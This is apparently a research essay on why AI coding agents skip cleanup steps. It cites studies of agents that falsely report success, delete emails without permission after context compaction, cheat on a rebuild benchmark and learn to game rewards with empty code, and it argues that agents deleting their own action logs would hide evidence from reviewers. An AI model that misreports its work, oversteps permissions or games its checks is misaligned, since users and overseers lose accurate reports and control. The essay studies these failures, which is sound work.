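*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains ordinary sessions recorded from start to finish, whereas collections of complaints contain only the sessions that went wrong. By September 2026, it held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public projects, including the 100 in which Liu and colleagues looked for requirements that users had left out. The developers had all chosen to publish their sessions, so they may not be typical users.

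Most sessions went reasonably well, with a language model scoring 87.5% of them at least 50 out of 100 for success. But users of Claude Code interrupted it or pushed back on 50.2% of prompts, while the agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

Baumann and colleagues sort pushback into corrections, rejections and reports of failure. "Delete that test script" and a request for a different calculation could both count as corrections, so we can't tell from the 50.2% figure how often people had to ask for cleanup.

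The researchers also measured how much of the agents' code survived. Users committed 59.4% of it and discarded 29.8%. Agents replaced most of the rest themselves before the user saved anything. Some of the discarded code may still have been useful. For example, a user is right not to commit a debugging script after it has helped to find a bug. An agent that deletes such a script itself is doing what the user would want, but the deletion also lowers the share of its code that survives.

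Code can also survive because nobody looked at it closely. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, 65.0% of its output survived, compared with 55.9% where people and agents shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues note that the agent's code may have been better suited to the task in those sessions, or the users may have checked it less. If they checked it less, some of what survived could be files the users never meant to keep.

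Zhong and colleagues found false accounts in 11% of the misuse reports they studied, but the rate in SWE-chat was lower. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by Transluce, an AI research group, which found that agents oversold their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. Transluce and Zhong's group used different definitions, but a gap is to be expected because people tend to file a report when an agent has already done something wrong.

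## Why do agents skip the last steps?

Suppose the coding agent fixes the date test and finishes with its local server still running. It may not know the user expects it to stop the server. It may know this but forget while looking for the bug. Or its training may have rewarded it only for passing tests, so it learned to finish as soon as the tests pass. The remedy depends on the cause. Telling the agent at the start to stop its servers should help if it didn't know, but may do little if it tends to forget.

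### Asking first, then watching

Researchers can find out what an agent knows by asking it, before it starts, what the finished job should look like. If it mentions stopping any servers and then leaves one running, it didn't skip that step out of ignorance. But its answer stays in its context, the text it can read while it works, and may remind it to do the step. Researchers can avoid this by asking one copy of the model and watching another do the job.

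Some completion conditions arise only during the task. An agent that doesn't expect to start a server may not mention one, even if it knows people want servers stopped. So it's also worth giving a separate copy of the agent a record of the work and asking what remains to be done.

If that copy mentions the server, the agent may have forgotten it or learned to stop early. Here is what each explanation predicts.

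| Test | The agent doesn't know | The agent forgets | Training taught it to stop early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a separate copy what remains to be done | It leaves out the server | It mentions the server | It mentions the server |
| Make the task longer or harder | Little change | More omissions | Little change |
| Ask "Is anything left to do?" just before the agent stops | Little change | Fewer omissions | Possibly fewer omissions |
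| Compare the model before and after training that rewards only passing tests | Little change | Little change | More omissions afterwards |

The causes can also overlap. For example, a model that was never rewarded for cleaning up may be worse at tracking what it has to clean up.

Studies of failed runs often can't separate these causes. *DevicesWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work across several devices, describes agents that declared a task complete without carrying out a required step. Either the step had never properly entered the agent's plan, or it dropped out during a long run. There is some evidence that knowing a rule isn't enough to make a model follow it, since the models Zhan and colleagues tested could translate safety rules correctly and still break them.

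### Why people leave the original in the photocopier

People often skip a final step they know about once they have reached their main goal. Psychologists call this a postcompletion error. The standard example is taking the copies and leaving the original in the photocopier.

In *Post-completion errors in problem solving*, Li, Blandford and colleagues had participants solve puzzles about moving people and objects across a river. Some puzzles also required them to send the empty boat (or whatever had carried everyone) back at the end, which is a kind of restoration. After reading a practice puzzle, all 36 people in the analysis correctly marked this step as required, and 33 rated it very important. But in later puzzles of the same kind, 25 of them left it out at least once. They made the error on 44 of 96 occasions.

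Ignorance of the instruction can't easily explain such a high rate, though a few people may have missed it in a later puzzle because the checklist covered only the practice one. People also omitted the step less often when they chose their moves from a menu that included the boat's name (32% of the time) than when they had to type their moves (59%).

In *The Effect of Interruptions on Postcompletion and Other Procedural Errors* (2008), Li, Blandford and colleagues used a routine job instead of a puzzle. Participants set the five parts of a simulated doughnut machine in sequence, started production and dismissed a report of how many doughnuts they had made. They then had to clean the machine before turning to another computer for the next order. In some trials, 75 seconds of mental arithmetic interrupted them.

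The 31 people in the analysis forgot to clean the machine in 29.8% of trials when they were interrupted just before cleaning, compared with 8.9% when the interruption came earlier and 8.6% when there was none. The researchers excluded two others who never cleaned the machine, because they might not have known they were supposed to.

Li and colleagues think that each step in a familiar job normally reminds people of the next one. An interruption just before cleaning removes that reminder, and by then the machine is already signalling the next order. People also tended to choose the wrong part of the machine straight after an interruption, so the effect isn't unique to last steps. Without an interruption, though, they made that mistake only 0.6% of the time, far less often than they forgot to clean.

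The researchers also ran a version in which only a third of the orders required cleaning, and each of those began with a notice. People forgot about 27% of the time, compared with 16% across all the trials in the first version. They had less practice at cleaning, and the notice came long before they needed it.

Li and colleagues also summarise three studies by Byrne and others in which people playing a computer game had to switch off a tracking device after destroying an enemy ship.

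- Byrne and Bovair (1997) gave some players letters to remember during the game. Players with a low memory capacity who had this extra load forgot the device about 75% of the time, compared with about 15% for high-capacity players without it.
- Chung and Byrne (2008) found that a moving cue just before the last step eliminated the error. A static cue earlier in the task had no reliable effect.
- Byrne and Davis (2006) tried praise, criticism and retraining, none of which helped more than practice alone. The error disappeared when they changed the game so that players had to switch off the device before they could reach the goal.

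The last result may explain why some unstated conditions are easier to meet than others. A robot that closes the fridge as soon as it has taken out the beer doesn't have to remember to close it at the end. But a coding agent may need its server until the test passes, so it can't stop the server early.

### Does a language model forget in the same way?

A language model can overlook something that it could still quote word for word, because its context keeps the text until the harness removes it, whereas a person's memory of an intention can fade within minutes.

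*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this difference. In one scenario, a user mentions putting a cello in the boot of a car, talks about other things and then says they have arrived. The model should remind them about the cello without being asked. For comparison, the researchers used the same conversations but asked the model directly where the cello was.

GPT-4o answered at least 98% of the direct questions correctly, even in conversations 100,000 tokens long. (A token is usually a word or part of one.) But it gave the reminder unprompted over 90% of the time in the shortest conversations and under 40% of the time in the longest. Similarly, the people who left the boat where it was knew that it had to go back.

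Forgetting is only part of the problem. GPT-4.1 gave the right reminder in 57.4% of one group of tasks, and in 100% when the user had also asked for a warning. The model had the same facts in both cases, but without the request it often didn't treat them as a reason to act. Similarly, an agent could know that it had started a server but not recognise that it should shut the server down.

Zhang and colleagues also gave a Qwen model a hard maths problem just before it was due to give the reminder. The model gave about 76% of the reminders after the problems that took the least reasoning, but only about 40% after those that took the most. Byrne and Bovair's players also did worse under load, but in Zhang's test the longer reasoning also put more text between the original remark and the reminder. Difficulty may matter as well as length, because after similar amounts of reasoning the model gave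 47.1% of the reminders if it had solved the maths problem and 37.8% if it hadn't.

Newer models remember more but can also give reminders that users don't need. GPT-5.2 on its highest reasoning setting gave 92.6% of the needed reminders when a conversation was 40,000 tokens long and the user made no other request at the same time. But in ordinary-length conversations, it also gave a reminder in more than half of the cases where the user no longer needed one. An agent that cleaned up this way would often overreach. Some of the scenarios involve debugging shortcuts that a programmer has forgotten to remove, but they test whether the model warns the programmer, so they don't measure cleanup by an agent.

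In *PM-Bench*, Liu and Gabriel (2026) found a similar trade-off when agents had to carry out 81 delayed tasks at the right moments during a simulated week. Agents that remembered more of the tasks also often acted at the wrong time. The best setup scored 65.1% on a measure that penalises both missed tasks and mistimed actions.

In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) studied something closer to a last step. Three models were given a writing task with a formatting rule, plus further work such as a maths problem. With one added maths problem, compliance with a rule to end on a particular phrase fell by 50 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.1 and by 17 for the other two models. Compliance with rules against using certain words hardly fell. Mittal suggests that a model can apply a prohibition with every word it writes, but has to retain an instruction about the ending until it gets there.

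Another possible explanation is that the models ended the piece of writing with the right phrase and then answered the maths problem below it, which would count as a failure. Each kind of rule also had only six examples. In another version, Mittal put the rule first and added a reminder at the end, which raised overall compliance to at least 90%. But that version left out the original writing task, so the models also had less to do.

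The parallel with the photocopier is still a hypothesis because none of these experiments interrupted an agent just before it was due to clean up. Researchers could copy the doughnut study by giving an agent an unrelated request either right after the date test passes or earlier in the task, and checking how often it leaves the server running.

### When a summary replaces the work so far

An agent can also lose the original wording of its instructions through compaction. When a long task has nearly filled the context, the harness usually has a model summarise the work so far, and the agent continues from the summary.

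Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not delete any until told to. In all 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, the user said something like "continue", and the agent deleted emails without permission in 30 of the sessions.

The loss of the instruction explains most of this, but not all. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the instruction, and in only two of the 25 where the summary kept it. When the researchers repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions.

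The agent used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from 2025. Across a wider set of tests, the summarising methods kept only 17% of such instructions on average.

Real coding sessions show smaller losses. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 44 sessions from the SWE-chat collection, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of these instructions, but the loss rate varied by type of instruction.

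| Kind of instruction | Missing from the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% |

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task. An agent can also recover a lost description of the product by reading its own files, but those files probably don't contain the user's instructions about how to work. "Delete your temporary files when you finish" seems like the kind of instruction that summaries often lose, although the study doesn't give a separate figure for cleanup.

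Even when a condition was never stated, so there is no instruction to lose, a summary might omit facts the agent needs to meet it, such as that it started a server or which time zone it needs to restore. The agent could then know exactly what users want and still not know that it has anything left to do. Neither study measured this kind of loss.

Salle and colleagues also found cheating that compaction can't explain. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild a program without copying the original or using the internet. On average, the first compaction summary omitted about one of the three rules, and the tenth omitted about two. But the agents had begun cheating before the first compaction, while the rules were still in their context.

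### Agents that say they have finished

An agent that stops too soon often still reports success. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 simulated customer-service runs by eight model families. In one kind of failure, an agent told the customer it had processed a refund when the company's database contained no refund.

The agents failed in 1,730 runs and falsely claimed success in 616 of them, which is 36% of the failures and about 6% of all runs. A program sorted the agents' final messages by their wording, and its labels matched human judgment on 91.5% of the 200 messages checked. The share of failures with a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking often argued that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

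Nearly half of the failures in airline and retail tasks included a false claim, compared with 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. Agents may be more careful, or find out about their mistakes sooner, when somebody else can see the outcome. But telecom was the only group of tasks with this check, so other differences could be responsible.

Advani also examined 1,879 failed AppWorld runs in which older coding agents had recorded whether they thought they had succeeded. The agents recorded success in 75.8% of these runs. They often looked up information, changed nothing and then declared the task complete.

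False claims also appear in other kinds of work:

- *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies 235 claims by coding agents as overstating their success. One agent wrote "All changes are in place" after updating a form, but other controls on the same page still worked in the old way.
- *CodeActionBench* (2026) had agents judge from camera images and other feedback whether a robot had completed its task. Three agent setups correctly reported 88% to 98% of their successes, but only 70.0%, 36.8% and 29.3% of their failures.

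These studies concern stated goals, not cleanup. A false report also doesn't show why the agent stopped, since an agent that forgot a step may sincerely report that it has finished. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) found that some simulated robot agents reported success after making no progress. The test couldn't distinguish whether they had misjudged the situation or simply used a success report as their normal way of ending a task. Some agents had the opposite problem. One model met the goal in 399 runs but failed to report it in 201 of them, mostly because it kept moving around.

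Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, tested whether agents can track their own progress. They told customer-service agents to end every message with a label for the current stage: gathering information, ready to act, partly done or completed. They then compared the labels with the actual state of the simulated system.

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 correctly labeled the stage of a task at least 90% of the time before they acted and 87% to 89% of the time once the task was complete, but only 6% to 12% of the time while it was partly done. When they were wrong partway through, they usually chose an earlier stage, so premature claims of completion were less common.

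GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, tended to report that work remained at the end of a task. After the researchers removed formatting that their checking program couldn't read, its labels were always correct in the middle of a task but correct only 48.1% of the time at the end. An agent like this may be less likely to stop early, but could keep working after it should have stopped.

Wang and colleagues also used scripted tasks to check whether models forget to report their progress as the instruction gets further away. Most models did better at the end of a task, when the instruction was furthest away, so distance alone can't explain the errors. Reminders helped, but not enough to close the gap.

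In another test, the researchers removed a tool the agent needed and told the agent that another system would handle the unfinished step. False claims of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. The agents may have confused having nothing left to do themselves with the task being finished. If a coding agent did the same when it lacked permission to stop its server, the user might never learn that the server was still running.

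### What a reward for passing tests teaches

Developers often train coding agents by letting them attempt many tasks and rewarding successful attempts. *CodeLift* (2026) describes giving a reward only when the code passes every test as a standard recipe. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that such a reward is faithful only if passing the tests means the agent has done what the task was meant to achieve. Passing doesn't mean that in the date example, because the test passes whether or not the server is still running.

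This reward can discourage cleanup without directly penalising it. In an invented example, two versions of an agent both fix the bug in 60% of attempts, but only one cleans up afterwards. If cleaning up never breaks anything, both earn an average reward of 0.60, and training favours neither. But if the tidy agent accidentally deletes something the test needs in one of every hundred otherwise successful attempts, its average falls to 0.594. Training will then slightly favour the agent that leaves a mess, even though nobody intended that. A penalty for taking extra steps would have the same effect.

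Evidence of the reverse problem is clearer. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve AI-written code, describes training that rewarded only the quality of the code, not whether it worked. The model learned to produce empty code or comments, which scored well. In another project, models learned that writing no code always counted as secure.

These results show that training can sacrifice something the reward leaves out. They are weaker evidence about cleanup, because writing no code raised those models' scores, whereas leaving a debugging script behind doesn't help an agent pass a test. A model may also have learned from human-written text to delete such scripts, as programmers do, and a reward that ignores cleanup wouldn't necessarily remove that habit.

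Rewarding an agent based on another model's judgment of the whole job could teach the agent to sound finished instead of checking its work. Advani asked five models to distinguish runs that had succeeded from those that falsely claimed success. The best scored 0.64, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges tended to believe confident final messages.

Researchers could test whether training causes agents to skip cleanup by training two copies of the same model on the same coding tasks. One copy would earn its reward for passing the tests, and the other only if it also stopped its servers and removed its leftovers. If both copies could still say what remained to be done, but the copy rewarded only for passing the tests left more of it undone, the difference would come from the reward and not from what the models knew.

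## When should an agent tidy up, ask, or leave things alone?

An agent that remembers everything it created, changed and started still has to decide whether to tidy up each item unprompted, ask the principal about it, or leave it alone. Agents have made serious mistakes both by forgetting to clean up and by deleting files that people wanted, so no single choice is safe for every item.

### Inferring generously or keeping to the words

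The main argument for inferring generously is that a principal who has to list every condition might as well do the job themselves. The user in the date example couldn't have mentioned a server that didn't exist yet. An agent that does only what the words require will therefore leave the user with a chore after many tasks. Asking about everything isn't a solution either, because an agent that asks fifty questions per task is slower than doing the work by hand, as Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) point out in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, a test of whether agents ask for help.

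Users know what they asked for but don't see the agent's guesses until it has acted on them. A user can delete a leftover script in seconds, but may never recover a folder that the agent mistook for rubbish and deleted.

People who want agents to follow instructions literally may also doubt that an agent is inferring a person's wishes when it seems to be. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced the task description with "xxxx" partway through and told agents they could ask for clarification. In a simulated household, GPT-5.6-Sol carried on with an ordinary action in 81.3% of its responses. The rate was 99.7% when the situation suggested an obvious next step, such as putting down an object it had just carried to a shelf, and 28.9% when it still had a choice to make. The experiment didn't involve cleanup, but it suggests that an agent might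 clear a table because clearing usually comes next, regardless of what the person wants.

However, no agent can do only what the user asked for. The user didn't ask for a server, a debugging script or a new time zone either. An agent that takes these extra steps to do the task can't reasonably use the wording of the request as a reason not to undo them. The argument for following the exact wording is much stronger for things that existed before the agent started, such as the user's folders.

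### A rule for choosing

The two sides can agree about the fridge and the folder once they take into account how likely a mistake is and how much it would cost. Let $p$ be the chance that the principal wants the agent to tidy something, $b$ the benefit if they do, $c$ the cost if they don't, and $k$ the cost of a question. The three choices are then worth:

$$\text{tidy: } p\,b-(1-p)\,c \qquad \text{ask: } p\,b-k \qquad \text{leave alone: } 0$$

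An agent that asks always incurs $k$, but it avoids $c$ because it acts only if the answer is yes. This assumes that the principal answers correctly. Leaving things alone has a value of 0 because the other two choices are measured against it. For a rented server, $b$ therefore grows with every hour of charges that stopping it would save.

Here are three invented cases, with $b = 1$ and $k = 0.5$.

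| Case | $p$ | $c$ | Tidy | Ask | Leave alone | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the agent's own scratch script | 0.97 | 2 | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0 | Delete it |
| Delete an old folder of unknown origin | 0.9 | 200 | −19.1 | 0.4 | 0 | Ask |
| Move that folder to a recoverable place | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | Move it and say so |

The agent is 90% sure that nobody wants the folder, but that isn't sure enough to delete it without asking. Tidying is better than asking only if $(1-p)\,c$ is less than $k$, where $p$ is the probability that tidying is right, $c$ is the harm if it's wrong, and $k$ is the burden of asking. To act without asking, the agent would have to be more than 75% sure to tidy up the script, more than 99.75% sure to delete the folder, and only more than 50% sure to move the folder.

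The result is different for the log of test results, which the hobbyist regards as clutter and the bank employee wants to keep. If the agent can't tell which of them it is working for, $p$ might be 0.5. If $c$ is 20, deleting the log is then worth −9.5, while asking and leaving it are both worth 0. The agent can do slightly better by leaving the log and mentioning it in its final message, which takes the user a few seconds to read and doesn't need an answer.

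How much a question delays the work also depends on when the agent asks it. If the user has gone to bed, stopping all work to wait for an answer could waste the night. The agent should finish everything else, leave the folder where it is, and ask at the end, together with any other questions.

The rule's main weakness is that $p$ is the agent's own estimate. Suppose the agent is 99.8% sure about the folder when it should be 90% sure. It calculates that deleting is worth 0.60 and asking 0.50, so it deletes the folder, but the true value of deleting is −19.1. A similar error about the script would do no harm, because deleting it is still the best choice at 87%. So when a mistake would be very harmful, the agent needs a better basis for its decision than its own confidence.

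### Checking the facts before acting

A stricter standard comes from Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*. They start from the idea that a request takes certain claims for granted. "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" assumes that only one reservation fits that description. Before the user loses the chance to object, each such claim must reach one of three states:

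- **Settled:** what the agent has observed shows that the claim is true. For example, a complete search finds one reservation.
- **Resolved:** the agent has asked, and the user has chosen a reservation or approved the action as it stands.
- **Disclosed:** the agent has told the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone.

In symbols, let $T$ be the set of claims that the request takes for granted, and let $S$, $R$ and $D$ be the sets of settled, resolved and disclosed claims. The agent may act if and only if

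$$T \subseteq S \cup R \cup D$$

A single claim outside all three sets therefore rules the action out. Zhao and colleagues quote a similar, older rule from agency law, under which an agent who "should realize the possibility of conflicting interpretations" of an instruction ordinarily isn't authorised to act.

This standard gives the same answers as the decision rule in the three invented cases. The agent can check its action record to see who wrote the script, only the user can resolve the doubt about the folder, and if the agent moves the folder, there is still time to tell the user. But the standard requires the agent to look or ask however small the chance of a mistake, so an overconfident agent can't use a low estimate of that chance to justify deleting the folder.

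The standard works less well for tastes, because an agent can't observe that a person wants the fridge closed the way it can observe that it wrote a file. If the robot applied the standard strictly, it would ask about the door or mention it every time, and most people would soon get tired of that.

### What agents did when a second record existed

Zhao and colleagues tested agents on 16 requests like the one about the flight, each involving an irreversible action. The agents' instructions described only their role. In some runs, two records fitted the description equally well, so the agent should have asked which one the user meant. The table shows how often agents acted without asking. The newest models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra.

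| Records that fit | What the search returned | 36 earlier agents acted | Newest models acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | That record | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two | Only the first | 79% | 93–100% |
| Two | Only the first, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| Two | The first, and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Two | Both | 20% | 0% |

When the search only counted a second record, the earlier agents still took the action in more than half of their runs. Most of these agents could report the count correctly in a separate test, so they had the information but didn't use it. The newest models opened the second record every time they saw a count, and then never took the action.

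Even the newest models acted when nothing indicated a second record. No agent could have done better, because if every permitted lookup returns the same results for one record as for two, an agent has no basis for treating the cases differently until it asks. Telling agents to be careful doesn't solve this. An instruction to do only what the user's words authorised cut the earlier agents' actions from 54% to 9% when the search returned a count, but it also made them act less often when there was only one record and no reason for caution.

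Another set of tasks was closer to tidying. In one, a user asks the agent to delete a folder and says it is empty, but the folder's record shows one item inside. Across these tasks, 27 of the earlier agents went ahead 28% of the time when the user made the false claim and 67% of the time when the user made no claim. The agents seem to have treated the claim as something to check. Writing down "I created this folder and nobody else has used it" before deleting a folder might help an agent in the same way, though the study didn't test that.

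The researchers also added a second customer with the same name and postcode to 87 tasks from a simulated online shop. When the shop's search returned the wrong customer first, 13 earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. These errors disappeared when the search required the customer's street and returned an account only if the street matched. With this search, the agents completed 66.5% of the tasks, compared with 66.0% when only one customer had that name and postcode.

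These experiments measure whether agents act on the wrong record, not whether they clean up. But an agent can make the same mistake when it looks for its own temporary folder and finds one with a likely name. Improving the search tool may help more than making the agent more cautious.

### Do agents ask when they should?

The decision rule is useful only if agents recognise when a question is worth asking. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a model to shorten 500 descriptions of software faults, leaving out important details. A simulated user with the full description could answer questions. When agents were made to ask, success rates rose by up to 74% compared with using the short description alone, and Claude Sonnet 4 got 89% of the way to its success rate with full information.

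By default, the agents almost never asked questions. The researchers then gave them instructions that encouraged questions to different degrees, with a mix of full and shortened descriptions. In this table, a missed question means the agent didn't ask when details were missing, and a needless question means it asked when it had the full description.

| Model | Missed, mild encouragement | Needless, mild | Missed, strong encouragement | Needless, strong |
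|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

When strongly encouraged to ask, only Claude Sonnet 4 got better at telling the two situations apart without asking many needless questions. Llama asked nearly every time, and Qwen never asked. All four models are now old, so these figures are less useful as a guide to current agents than as a warning that an instruction like "Ask if anything is unclear" can have very different effects on different models.

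The Claude Sonnet models read the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. DeepSeek-v2 asked straight away, often about technical details that a user wouldn't know. An agent that finds an unfamiliar file should likewise check its action record before asking the user who created the file.

In Trinh and colleagues' benchmark, the gaps appear only as the agent works. Each of the 300 programming and database tasks has three to five gaps. One task, for example, is to count "quick pit stops" in racing data that doesn't define "quick". The agent can ask a simulated person, who answers only questions about a real gap. The table shows how often models solved a task in at least one of three attempts.

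| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, agent must ask | Programming tasks, full information | Programming tasks, agent must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

The researchers kept only tasks that agents almost never solved without asking, so ordinary work would show a smaller drop. They also scored the questions themselves. Precision is the share of questions that addressed a real gap, recall is the share of gaps that the agent asked about, and the score combines them:

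$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so it scores 14.5%. The best score in the test was 57.5%, for Claude Opus 4.6 on the database tasks.

The GPT models seldom noticed that anything was missing. Claude often noticed, but in 45% of one group of failures it acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. When Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model with a reward for useful questions and a penalty for irrelevant ones, it asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions about programming, and training on programming tasks improved its questions about databases.

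Claude found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% from the description alone. A long list of questions at the start would therefore miss most of them. It would probably miss most cleanup questions too, because the agent doesn't come across something like an old folder until it is working.

Both benchmarks concern information the agent needs to reach the stated goal, and neither measures cleanup. A question about an old folder is even easier to skip, because the date test passes whether or not the agent asks.

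### Clean up only what you made

An agent can't do a calculation for every file, so simple rules are useful. The most common is to clean up only what the agent made. This works because an agent usually knows what its own files are for, which makes $p$ high, and can often recreate them, which makes $c$ low.

But a file the agent created can stop being safe to delete while the agent is still working. Suppose the user finds the debugging script handy and adds a function to it. Deleting the script would now destroy the user's work. As with the time zone, the agent should check that nobody else has changed a file before deleting it.

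Tidying up is harder in shared work spaces, where two agents may each start a server and write temporary files to the same folder. File ownership records often don't help, because agents usually run under the user's account and the system lists the user as the owner of everything. Names and dates are weak evidence too. Agents can avoid the problem by using a separate folder for each task and labelling anything they rent. If they haven't done this and the action record doesn't show who created a file, an agent should treat the file as somebody else's, leave it alone and mention it.

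A drawback of this principle is that if an agent crashes and leaves a server running, no later agent will stop it, because none of them started it. The principal can give one agent explicit permission to remove such leftovers, but somebody first has to report that they exist.

Suppose a robot in a shared kitchen has just washed its own pan and sees a housemate's dirty mug. Washing the mug would be a favour and not part of finishing the task, so the robot should do it only if it has nothing better to do. The principle can seem unhelpfully strict here, because the housemate would probably be glad to have the mug washed and a mistake would do little harm. Under the decision rule, those are reasons enough to wash it. But the rule leaves out the robot's time, so the same reasoning would have the robot wash every mug in the house.

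### Reversible steps and reports

Moving the old folder was better than deleting it because the user could get it back. This advantage depends on nobody needing the folder in the meantime. If a program reads it every night to prepare invoices, moving it could stop the invoices. With $c$ at 30 instead of 1, moving the folder is worth −2.1, and the agent should ask after all.

A reversible step sometimes fails to do the job. Moving files to another folder on a full disk, for example, frees no space. If a leftover file is a copy of customers' private data, the principal may not want it to be recoverable. The agent should then delete the copy permanently, provided its action record shows that it made the copy and that the original is intact.

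A reversible step also protects the user only if they know about it. Zhao and colleagues gave 13 of the earlier agents a tool for undoing their action, and agents that had previously held back acted more often. But of the 12 agents that acted when the search counted a second record, 11 told the user about it in no more than half of those runs.

The agent should therefore report what it moved, where it put it and how long the user has to retrieve it, along with anything it left behind on purpose, such as the log. A complete list can still be hard to use, so if the agent deleted forty temporary files and moved one folder, the folder should come first and the files can share a line. Reporting a permanent deletion afterwards is honest, but it's too late for the user to object. The same is true if the user runs agents overnight and doesn't read the report until the bin has emptied itself.

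### Why an agent shouldn't tidy away its own record

An agent should keep the record of its own actions because people need it to check the agent's work. The principles so far would allow the agent to delete this record, since it may have written the file itself, the task is over, and the file takes up space.

In the date example, suppose the agent restores the time zone, stops the server and deletes its script. The more thoroughly it cleans up, the less evidence of its work remains on the computer. If the user discovers a week later that their unsaved edits were damaged, the list of commands the agent ran may be the only way to find out whether it damaged them. Agents also sometimes falsely claim to have run tests, and the list can show whether they did.

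The decision rule can't be trusted here because an agent that doesn't know it has made an error will see no reason to keep the record, so it will set $c$ too low in exactly the cases where the record matters most. A reviewer also couldn't tell an agent that was hiding something from one that was merely tidy, since both would delete the same files. Deleting the record should therefore be subject to a fixed prohibition that, like Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb conditions, takes priority over both the request and tidiness.

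It should cover the list of commands and changes, the agent's messages, the project's saved history, and any test results that the agent's report relies on. The agent should keep the log of test results until the user has accepted the work, for the hobbyist as well as for the bank, because the log is evidence that the repair is sound. The hobbyist can easily delete it a day later.

Records can't grow forever, because logs have filled up some users' disks. The principal can set a time limit, and the harness or another program can delete old records when it expires. The agent shouldn't choose the limit for records of its own actions. If a log contains a password, there is a good reason to delete the log, but the agent should tell the principal, who can remove the password and keep the rest.

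### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to go beyond their instructions and understand people's intentions and values, so that they can use good judgement in situations the instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new part, "consider context carefully", covers how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's view of what people want. Models should also follow relevant social and professional norms and consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions. These last two points cover most of the date example, since a professional programmer would stop the server and could foresee what happens to forgotten edits.

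OpenAI's more specific rules for agents date from September 2025. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), an agent should act only within an agreed scope, like a consultant under contract. The scope may be agreed explicitly or implicitly, and covers permitted actions, subgoals and costs. The agent should also cause as little disruption as possible, prefer reversible actions, and minimise and disclose irreversible ones. In a March 2026 explanation of the Spec, OpenAI expects agents to fill in details that a request leaves out while carefully controlling their real-world side effects.

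These rules support moving the old folder and reporting the move, rather than deleting the folder. They help less in deciding what a user has implicitly agreed to. It can also be unclear which choice is least disruptive, because leaving a server alone avoids disruption now but may cause some later when the bill arrives.

In January 2026, Anthropic announced a new constitution for its Claude models, with more emphasis on character. The central aim is for Claude to be a good and wise agent that shows skill and judgement in real decisions. Anthropic also gives Claude more specific guidelines, which often supply knowledge or context that it lacks, and wants it to put these ahead of more general forms of helpfulness. The guidelines should never conflict with the constitution. These are broad aims, and they don't settle how far Claude should go in meeting unstated standards, what counts as its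 scope, or which side effects it should undo. (The announcement only summarises a much longer document, so it can't show that the constitution lacks rules on these points.)

On this evidence, OpenAI's published rules give more direct guidance about scope and side effects, but both companies leave a lot to the model's judgement. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, which suggests that the rules for agents haven't changed much. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. For cleanup, an example about deleting an unfamiliar folder in a shared project would teach more than one about deleting an agent's own scratch script.

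## How can proper finishing be tested?

The date test can't show whether the agent stopped its server, restored the time zone or left the user's files alone. Writing a separate check for each of these would still miss messes the tester didn't predict, such as a leftover debugging script with an unexpected name. A more general method is *state comparison*, in which the tester records the state of the environment before and after the task and examines every difference.

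### Comparing before and after

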